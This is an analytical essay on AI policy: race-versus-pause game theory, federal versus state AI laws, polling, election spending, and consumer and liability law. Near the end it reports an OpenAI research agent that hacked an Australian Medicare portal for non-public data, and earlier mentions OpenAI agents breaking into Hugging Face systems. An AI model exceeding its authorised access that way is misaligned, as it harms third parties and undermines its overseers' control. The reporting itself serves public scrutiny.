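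Abiri argues that giving up safeguards brings neither a lasting lead nor security. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, which would spread more easily without disclosure duties and liability. Later, AI could guide small groups through making biological weapons, and a country that had dropped its safety tests and its screening of DNA orders would find it harder to stop them. In the long term, competitors might rush to deploy AI that nobody can control. Beating China would not remove any of these dangers, because criminals can misuse American models and American companies can lose control of them.

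The argument about security is convincing within limits. A country that leads in AI but can't protect its hospitals from cyberattacks has gained little safety from its lead. But some AI strengthens defence, and Abiri's argument doesn't show that every rule is worth the delay it causes.

The shrinking gap is weaker evidence. It shows that light regulation did not preserve the American lead, but a test score doesn't measure military power. AI has also since begun to speed up AI research, which might let the leader pull away again. Trump's supporters could use the same figure to argue that a country with such a small lead would lose it in even a short pause. Abiri's case therefore supports safeguards that cause little delay better than it supports a pause by one country.

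### A halt in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask whether a country might pause for selfish reasons. They use game theory, which studies how one party's best choice depends on what another does. In their model, two countries each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. The pause is temporary, and one country eventually builds superintelligence anyway. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 superintelligence statement.

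The model has four main variables:

- **The capability gap** is how far one country is ahead. A larger gap gives the leader a better chance of winning.
- **The winner's advantage**, W, is how much better it is to win than to see the rival win safely. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- **The cost of losing control**, C, falls on both countries, whichever one built the system. The researchers measure it against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1, and allow it to be much larger.
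- **Technological uncertainty** reduces the effect of a country's lead, and of racing, on who wins.

A country's expected payoff is then:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the country keeps control of its superintelligence if it wins, and r is the same chance for its rival. Roussel and colleagues set this chance at 100 percent for a country that paused and 85 percent for one that raced. They base the 15 percent risk of losing control on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

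### A two-country example

The payoffs and chances of winning in this example are invented, but the formula and the 15 percent risk come from the model. The scale is 100 times the model's to avoid small decimals. Two equally capable countries value a safe win at 100 points and a safe loss at 20. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80 percent chance.

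If both countries pause, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60 points. A country that races against a paused rival wins 80 percent of the time. Each win is worth an average of 85 points minus 15 percent of C, the harm from losing control, measured in points. In the other 20 percent of cases, the country loses the race safely and gets 20 points. Its expected score is therefore 72 minus 0.12C, so racing is better than pausing only if C is below 100.

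If the rival races, pausing is worth 33.6 minus 0.12C and racing is worth 51 minus 0.15C, so pausing is better only when C exceeds 580.

| Cost of losing control | Rival pauses: pause or race | Rival races: pause or race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 or 66 | 27.6 or 43.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 200 | 60 or 48 | 9.6 or 21 | Do the same as the rival |
| 800 | 60 or −24 | −62.4 or −69 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

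At a cost of 50, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, yet both end up with 43.5 points instead of the 60 they could have had. Trump's argument fits this case. At a cost of 200, either a shared pause or a shared race can last, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Roussel and colleagues call this "Trust". At a cost of 800, each country would pause even if it knew its rival was racing.

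Both thresholds fall if losing the race matters less. If a safe loss were worth 60 points instead of 20, a country would match a rival's pause if the cost were above zero, and would pause against a racing rival if it were above 240. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore make a pause more attractive to both sides.

An unequal race makes a pause harder for the country that is behind. Suppose the leader wins 80 percent of the time when both make the same choice, but the follower can raise its own chance from 20 to 50 percent by racing while the leader pauses. With a safe loss again worth 20 and a cost of 200, pausing is the leader's best choice in the model whatever the follower does. The follower gets 36 points if it pauses too and 37.5 if it races, so it races. It would join the pause only if the cost rose above 220.

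This partly reverses Trump's reasoning. In the model, a clear leader has less to gain from racing than a close competitor, so a larger American lead would make pausing easier for the United States. But it could also give China more reason to race, unless China sufficiently feared a loss of control or received something in exchange.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, pausing makes superintelligence completely safe, which is a generous assumption. If a pause reduced the risk of losing control only from 15 percent to 10 percent in the equal example, and nothing else changed, a country would match a rival's pause only if it rated the harm from losing control above 440, instead of 100. The case for a halt therefore depends on whether researchers could use the time well, which Amodei and his critics disagree about.

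Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The countries choose only once, whereas real governments could respond to each other's moves for years. The countries also can't choose to keep developing AI with stronger safeguards, which the researchers suspect might be best in some circumstances. Other countries don't take part, and more competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain. Each country acts as a single rational player, although an American president may care more about the next election than about the following decade. The race ends with the first superintelligence, so the loser can't build a dangerous one of its own.

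No one knows how much harm losing control of AI would do, so governments will act on their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it is a poor guide to what the people now in charge believe. Trump has since called the warnings "a hoax". If he means it, he expects almost no harm, and the model predicts that he will race with a close rival whatever the public thinks.

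The model also doesn't include verification, which Roussel and colleagues mention in a footnote as one of the practical obstacles that could defeat a pause even when both countries want one. In the equal example with a cost of 200, a country should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, but it may not know which its rival is doing. Given the payoffs, it should pause only if it puts the chance that its rival is secretly racing below about 51 percent. A government that put the chance at 60 percent would race. If inspections lowered its estimate to 40 percent, pausing would become the better choice, even though neither country's interests had changed.

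## Democratic control: who may stop AI or its rules

Within each country, the camps that want to race, pause or regulate AI all say the public should decide which to do. Each accuses its opponents of taking that decision away from the public, but they mean different groups of people by "the public".

Advocates of a pause want everyone whom advanced AI would affect to have a say in whether it is developed. The 2023 letter objected to "unelected tech leaders" making the choice, and people outside a few companies still have no vote on whether those companies train a stronger model. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance seemed content to leave the matter to the companies. Lexie White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that he said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," or else build a defence against it. If the public did decide, as the advocates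 want, it might let development continue.

Supporters of suspending state AI laws take democratic control to mean control by the national electorate. If developers follow California's rules in every state, Texans live with laws from a legislature they didn't elect. California has only 52 of the 435 votes in the U.S. House.

Supporters of safeguards think the voters of each state should decide how AI is regulated there. Alvarez, of the Center for American Progress, said that blocking state laws would "silence the only voices trying to keep this technology accountable". On this view, members of Congress from other states shouldn't cancel a law that Colorado's elected legislators passed to protect Coloradans.

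The complaint about California is fair for a law on training AI models, since developers sell the same model nationwide. But it is weak against a Colorado law on loans to Coloradans, which doesn't affect loans in Texas.

### Who voted, who could object and who can reverse it

House members never voted on the 2025 suspension alone, so a member who wanted the tax cuts in the same bill had to accept the suspension too. The Senate voted on the clause separately and removed it by 99 to 1. The later plan to put a suspension in the defence bill had the same flaw, since few members want to vote against the armed forces' budget. Some senators also tried to use the defence bill for a different purpose, an AI antitrust exemption that would have made an agreed slowdown easier.

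Nobody voted on President Trump's executive order of December 2025, though states can fight lawsuits brought under it or refuse its grants. The order is most troubling where it offers states money if they promise not to enforce a law, because state officials could suspend a law that their legislature had passed. Governor Hochul of New York also acted by order when she halted permits for large data centres. Her halt has more democratic support than Trump's order because New York's legislature had passed a similar halt, but her order has no end date.

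The EU followed the fullest procedure. The directly elected Parliament and the governments in the Council changed the AI Omnibus considerably before approving it, about seven months after the Commission proposed it. The main weakness was the lack of an impact assessment, which left legislators with an estimate of what companies would save but no full study of what people would lose while the high-risk duties were postponed. The delay is also hard to undo, because the Parliament generally can't introduce an EU law itself and would have to wait for the Commission to propose one.

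Company executives decide on voluntary slowdowns themselves. A single company needs no public vote to do less, and Anthropic's customers could still buy from a competitor during its six-week training delay. If all the leading developers agreed to slow down, customers would not have that option, and the decision would still rest with the unelected leaders criticized in the 2023 letter.

| Halt | Who voted | Who could object | Who can reverse it |
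|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension in the 2025 budget bill | The House on the whole bill, the Senate on the clause | Members of Congress; states had no vote | A later Congress, if it had passed |
| Executive order against state AI laws | Nobody | States, in court or by refusing grants | This president or a later one; Congress, by passing a law |
| EU AI Omnibus | Parliament and the Council | Member governments, companies and consumer groups, before the votes | Parliament and the Council, after a Commission proposal |
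| New York's halt on data centre permits | Nobody, though legislators passed a similar bill | Developers, in court | The governor, or the legislature by passing a law |
| Anthropic's training delay | Nobody outside the company | Shareholders and customers, informally | Anthropic, at any time |

### States as testing grounds

The Center for American Progress calls the states "the laboratory of American democracy". The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can avoid a rule that fails, and Congress can copy one that works.

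States have been experimenting with AI laws. They had enacted only one by 2016 but more than 131 by 2024, according to figures that Migineishvili and colleagues cite. But an experiment is useful only if it runs long enough to produce results. Colorado replaced its first AI Act before the law applied to anyone, so other states could learn about the politics of such a law but not whether it reduced discrimination. A ten-year suspension would have stopped many other experiments just as early.

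The quality of the experiments also depends on who designs them. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI. They analysed the reports that 18 of these had published, scoring how deeply each discussed AI's benefits and risks in different parts of the economy. The reports gave more weight to the benefits and tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely. This is evidence against the view that state governments are hostile to AI. It also gives less reason to trust that they know which harms to regulate, particularly as many lack technical expertise.

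Brandeis's condition, that the rest of the country bears no risk, holds fairly well for lending. Researchers can compare applicants in Colorado with similar people in Utah, and a bad rule would mostly hurt Coloradans. The condition doesn't hold for frontier models. If California's SB 53 makes a developer more careful, people in Utah get the same safer model, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare with. If a rule delays the model, people in Utah also have to wait.

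A state's decision not to regulate can also affect its neighbours. If a developer in a state without safety rules loses control of a model, it could harm people anywhere. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company's systems. The laboratory argument therefore supports leaving hiring, lending and therapy to the states, but the risk that frontier training poses to other states favours a national rule. That risk doesn't justify suspending state rules before a national one exists, because residents of every state would then lose whatever protection California's law gives them.

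### What polls asked about a pause

Most Americans support a pause on AI when a pollster presents it together with regulation. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* surveyed 1,509 US adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025 about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven percent supported the pause, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were unsure.

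The question's wording encourages support for the pause. It attributes the idea to "some experts" and mentions no downsides, and people who mainly want stronger regulation also have a reason to agree. The result is good evidence that people will back a pause and safeguards together, but it doesn't show how many would still want the pause if they could have the safeguards without it.

A question about speed alone produced a smaller majority. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March 2026 about AI's "current pace". Fifty-seven percent thought AI was moving too fast, 26 percent thought the pace was right and 2 percent thought it was too slow. But 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent pessimistic, so not everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast should be counted as an opponent of it.

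On safeguards, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 8 percent "too much" and 26 percent "about the right amount". "Too little" was the answer of 77 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of independents. If the 65 percent result and Verasight's 67 percent held for the same group of people, anywhere from 32 to 65 percent could want both a pause and more regulation, so the two results don't establish that about two-thirds of the country wants both. Verasight's joint question is better evidence of the overlap.

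### State laws and China in the polls

Few voters want to block state laws outright. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. Even among Republicans, only 20 percent would bar them. The institute combines the first two groups and correctly reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority, but the largest group might accept a federal ceiling once Congress had passed its own rules. The poll therefore shows little support for a suspension like the one in 2025, but it is consistent with a bargain like the FRONTIER Act.

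*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News survey of registered voters, which also found little agreement on who should regulate AI. A politician who cites the survey to support federal or state control is therefore claiming too much. Voters agreed more about the pace of development. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

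Mentioning China can change some people's answers. In an older survey, America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Afterwards, 33 percent wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, probably up from 19 percent (the group reports a "14% increase", which probably means percentage points). Even then, two-thirds did not choose the fastest option. Asking people twice can encourage them to react to the new information, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary life. Seventy-four percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. This distrust is a greater problem for a pause that depends on a treaty than for domestic safeguards.

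More recent polls suggest that most voters accept the trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. One reason may be that few Americans believe the country has a lead. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults from 22 to 28 June, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were equal and a third weren't sure. People who think China is already ahead may not take Trump's warning about losing the lead as he intends.

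### Campaign money from both camps

The companies and investors who disagree about AI rules also tried to influence who would write them. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Molly White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats.

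The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the network's biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. The network's main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

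Both camps say they are defending the public's right to decide, but a few rich people and companies paid for much of the campaign on each side. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June the safeguard camp had spent nearly $28 million and its opponents $22 million.

Their biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat therefore did not give Leading the Future a nominee opposed to regulation.

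After that race, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The table shows the New York primary and seven general election races. Its figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. In four of the seven general election races, some or all of the money was spent on the earlier primary.

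| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7 to 51.1 percent |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 percent |
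| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won, 50.3 to 43.7 percent |
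| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in two of its five races here, and so did Public First. Party explains the general election results better than either network's money, because the Republican lost six of the seven races no matter which side had helped. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

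The South Carolina race is the best evidence that AI itself moved some votes. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and proposed a two-year halt on new data centres. She won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Friedman also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI or data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combines worries about electricity bills with worries about superintelligence, and the answers don't show which policy those voters wanted.

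Chenoweth (2026) reported in August, in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, that the networks also spent on state elections. Leading the Future funded a committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Donalds won and will replace Ron DeSantis, who had opposed suspending state AI laws. A governor who shares the network's views could veto new AI rules in Florida even without a federal suspension of state AI laws.

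### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027. They plan many bills on AI and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican majority mostly promoted AI development. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills reach a vote and be able to summon AI executives and officials to testify. They can also keep another suspension of state AI laws out of the defence bill.

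The change will matter in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the AI legislation. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, said in September that Congress should find "the proper guardrails" but not "handcuff our country", and that expecting China to copy American limits was "extremely naive". A Democratic chair could give more time to bills that Guthrie would have held back. But some Democrats want to halt data centres or frontier training, while others want only safeguards. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes one senator's proposal for a select committee, made while Democrats were still debating how to move quickly. Such a committee could combine work now split among several committees, but it would take time to set up.

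Passing a law will be much harder than holding a hearing. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Friedman counted at least seven Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans, which would give them about 54 if they lost none of their own. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need about six Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With the 258 House seats NBC projected, Democrats would need 32 House Republicans and about 13 Republican senators.

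These numbers make a national pause very unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. They also make his executive order hard to override, because Congress can do so only by passing a law. Narrow safeguards have a better chance because some Republicans already support them.

Democrats could put such safeguards in a defence or spending bill, since a president can't veto one clause and sign the rest. But Republicans chose the same method for the suspension, and Democrats would deserve the same criticism unless their leaders let members vote on the AI rules separately.

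## Consumer protection: whether existing law is enough

Millions of people already talk to chatbots, and software sorts job and loan applications. Suspending AI laws would remove the rules written for these systems, while pausing frontier training would leave the systems running. In both cases, people harmed by existing AI would have to rely on general law, mainly consumer protection, product liability, discrimination and privacy law.

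David Sacks and other supporters of suspension think general law is enough. It can be when victims know that AI harmed them, can prove how, and can sue a company able to pay, but often at least one of these conditions is missing. Some laws written for AI have also protected people poorly, and New York City's law on hiring software is the best-studied example.

### What a claimant must prove in the United States

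The main federal consumer protection law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to them or competition. Individuals can't sue under this law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, but usually can't fine a company for a first violation. States have similar laws, and most let consumers sue, but many require proof of a financial loss.

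Injured people can sue for themselves under product liability law, but they must prove that the product was already defective when it left the maker. If they claim the design was defective, many states also require them to show that a safer one was feasible. US courts haven't settled whether software, including AI, counts as a product. Product liability also seldom covers purely financial losses, such as the salary someone loses when hiring software wrongly rejects them.

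### Decisions that applicants can't see

She could sue for discrimination instead. Suppose the software advanced 200 of the 500 men and 150 of the 500 women it ranked. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

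The rejected woman sees only a short email. She may not know that software ranked her, and she can't calculate the rates without everyone else's results. A court could order the employer to hand over those results, but usually only after she has filed a lawsuit with enough facts to survive a request to dismiss it. Most of those facts are in the employer's files. Even with the figures, she might lose if the employer showed that the software measured something the job required.

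Discrimination law already covers a person whom an AI system discriminates against, but she lacks the information she needs to sue, which notices and audits could supply. If a legislature suspended only the duties to provide them, she would keep her right to sue but have much less chance of using it.

### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

Harm from a chatbot can be easier to trace, because a record of the conversations often survives. Several families sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let one of these cases proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The family still had to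 prove that the app was defective and had caused their son's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

A US bankruptcy automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. People with unsecured claims, such as injured users, then share whatever remains after the company pays its secured lenders and the costs of the case. In early December the company reported a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If $20 million of that were left for unsecured claims totalling $200 million, each creditor would get 10 cents on the dollar, or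 $500,000 for a family with a $5 million claim. Insurance or a solvent co-defendant might pay the family more.

Supporters of general law can point out that lawsuits put pressure on Character.AI. But the lawsuits didn't stop the service, which the company says will keep running under its new owner. Compulsory insurance would protect families if the company went bankrupt, though a legislature would have to require it before the harm occurred.

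State attorneys general had more influence on the sale. Two days after the filing, a large group of them told the court that any sale had to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", including child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They did not object to a sale at that point but reserved the right to do so. The platform had more than 20 million monthly users, and KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) raised the question of what would happen to their private conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, TechSpot reported. The company now says it will transfer user data to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

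### Investigations by the FTC and the states

The FTC used its general powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, as first reported by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Asking for both incident records and marketing makes sense under a ban on deception, because investigators can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. The FTC is using the demands to gather evidence, not to accuse either company of breaking the law.

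The FTC can act without Congress, and it can obtain records that customers can't. But the ban on deception doesn't set a standard for how securely a company must contain its agents. The ban on unfair practices might, if the FTC could prove substantial harm to consumers. The commission's priorities also change. After its July proposal on state AI bias rules, people who want protection from biased software may not want to rely on the FTC alone.

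The states have investigated too. On 4 August, attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) lists records of that incident and of any earlier one in which an OpenAI model or agent entered a computer system without authorisation. Eight states then sued OpenAI in October over its marketing of ChatGPT. These actions are good evidence that states are using general law, but they concern large companies and widely reported events. An attorney general is much less likely to investigate a small firm that rejects an applicant without explanation.

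### Europe's new liability rules for software

The EU's new product liability rules remove some of the obstacles that American claimants face. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product. The directive works through national laws, which member states had to prepare by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the previous rules.

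A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes the new right to evidence as the directive's most significant innovation. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible.

A European family could bring a claim like those against Character.AI under the directive, which covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. The family could ask the court to order the company to disclose its safety tests, and if the company refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The court could also presume a defect, or its link to the death, if the family showed that this was likely but that the technology made it excessively difficult to prove. The company could try to rebut either presumption.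 A successful claim would still be of little help to the family if the company had no money.

The directive doesn't help the rejected job applicant, because discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss don't by themselves give rise to a claim. The EU's delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties weakens this general law as well as postponing the Act's own protection. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A patient injured by an AI medical device could probably use a breach of the AI Act to trigger this presumption, but the relevant duties don't apply until August 2028. Until then, the patient would have to rely on the ordinary rules for medical devices or prove the defect by other means.

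### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to give job applicants the information they lack. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. The auditor compares the tool's results for people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. An employer can owe up to $1,500 per violation per day.

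Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look up 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices from only 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if, for instance, the tool's score counts for more than any other factor in the decision. Each employer judges this for itself, so two employers using identical software can have different duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one.

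Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. Most of the published results satisfied the four-fifths rule, but missing data could have hidden violations. For example, if an audit counts 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 40 advance, the ratio of the two rates is 80 percent, which just meets the rule. But if the audit left out 50 more women who didn't state their sex, and 10 of them advanced, the women's true rate would be 33 percent and the ratio 67 percent. The researchers also found employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address,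 which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency responsible. That agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

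### Weak rules and weak enforcement

A critic of safeguards could cite New York's law as proof that audits don't work, and a supporter could blame the city for not enforcing it. Both are partly right, and ineffective audits need a different remedy from poor enforcement.

| Problem in New York | Source of the problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether their own software counts | Rule | Cover any software that influences the decision, as Colorado's new law does |
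| An employer can publish evidence of severe bias and still comply | Rule | Set a limit, or require a correction |
| Missing data can hide a violation | Rule | Make auditors report how missing data could change the result |
| Nobody keeps a central collection of audits | Rule | Require employers to file them with the city |
| The hotline loses complaints | Enforcement | Train the staff and repeat the test calls |
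| Officials overlook faulty audits | Enforcement | Follow the agency's own procedures and consult technical staff |

Better enforcement alone would achieve little, because an employer that considers itself exempt publishes no audit for officials to check. Wright and colleagues also read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, so some of the passivity that the Comptroller criticised may come from the law itself.

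Employers also have a weak incentive to comply. At $1,500 a day, a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published audit that revealed bias could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. An employer that fears a bad result may prefer to risk the penalty. Lawmakers could strengthen the incentive by raising the penalty, or by giving employers some protection if they publish a bad result and promptly correct the tool.

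Self-reporting has caused similar trouble inside the city government. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes criticism of the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report documented a record number of tools.

None of these studies shows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* argues that the law's design makes that impossible to know.

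### Early results from disclosure rules

The EU requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how one company checked whether its chatbot complied. The product's name, an icon and an opening message already made it clear that users were dealing with AI. Checking and documenting this took about two hours, and the company didn't have to change anything. This is only one company, but its experience suggests that a simple disclosure duty can take very little work to meet and also achieve very little where companies already disclose. The duty matters more for companies that would rather let users think they are talking to a person.

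A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that enforcement of this law and of the EU's transparency rules is weak, partly because state governments have few AI experts. A developer might rationally break the disclosure rule if an honest answer would expose it to a lawsuit over a more expensive breach of copyright or privacy law. New York's employers face the same temptation, which makes enforcement most important where the hidden information would be most useful to the public.

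### The Medicare breach

Debates about consumer protection usually concern products people use or decisions made about them. A breach in Australia showed that a frontier developer's internal work can also endanger people who have no dealings with the company.

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It ran inside the company without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

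| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

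OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying much the same. If the agent had taken a patient's records, a law against misleading customers might not have helped, because the patient need not have been an OpenAI customer. Australia lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

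Criminal law raised a similar problem. Albanese didn't directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government review has since suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

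A pause limited to training new models would have left OpenAI free to run this agent. A duty to report incidents would have helped more, but only after the company found the breach. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have learned of the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Nearly eight weeks had passed by then, and only closer monitoring of the agents could have shortened that period. The reporting duty would also need to cover incidents in which nobody was hurt and require the company to warn the affected country. Neither California's nor New York's law would clearly have done so.

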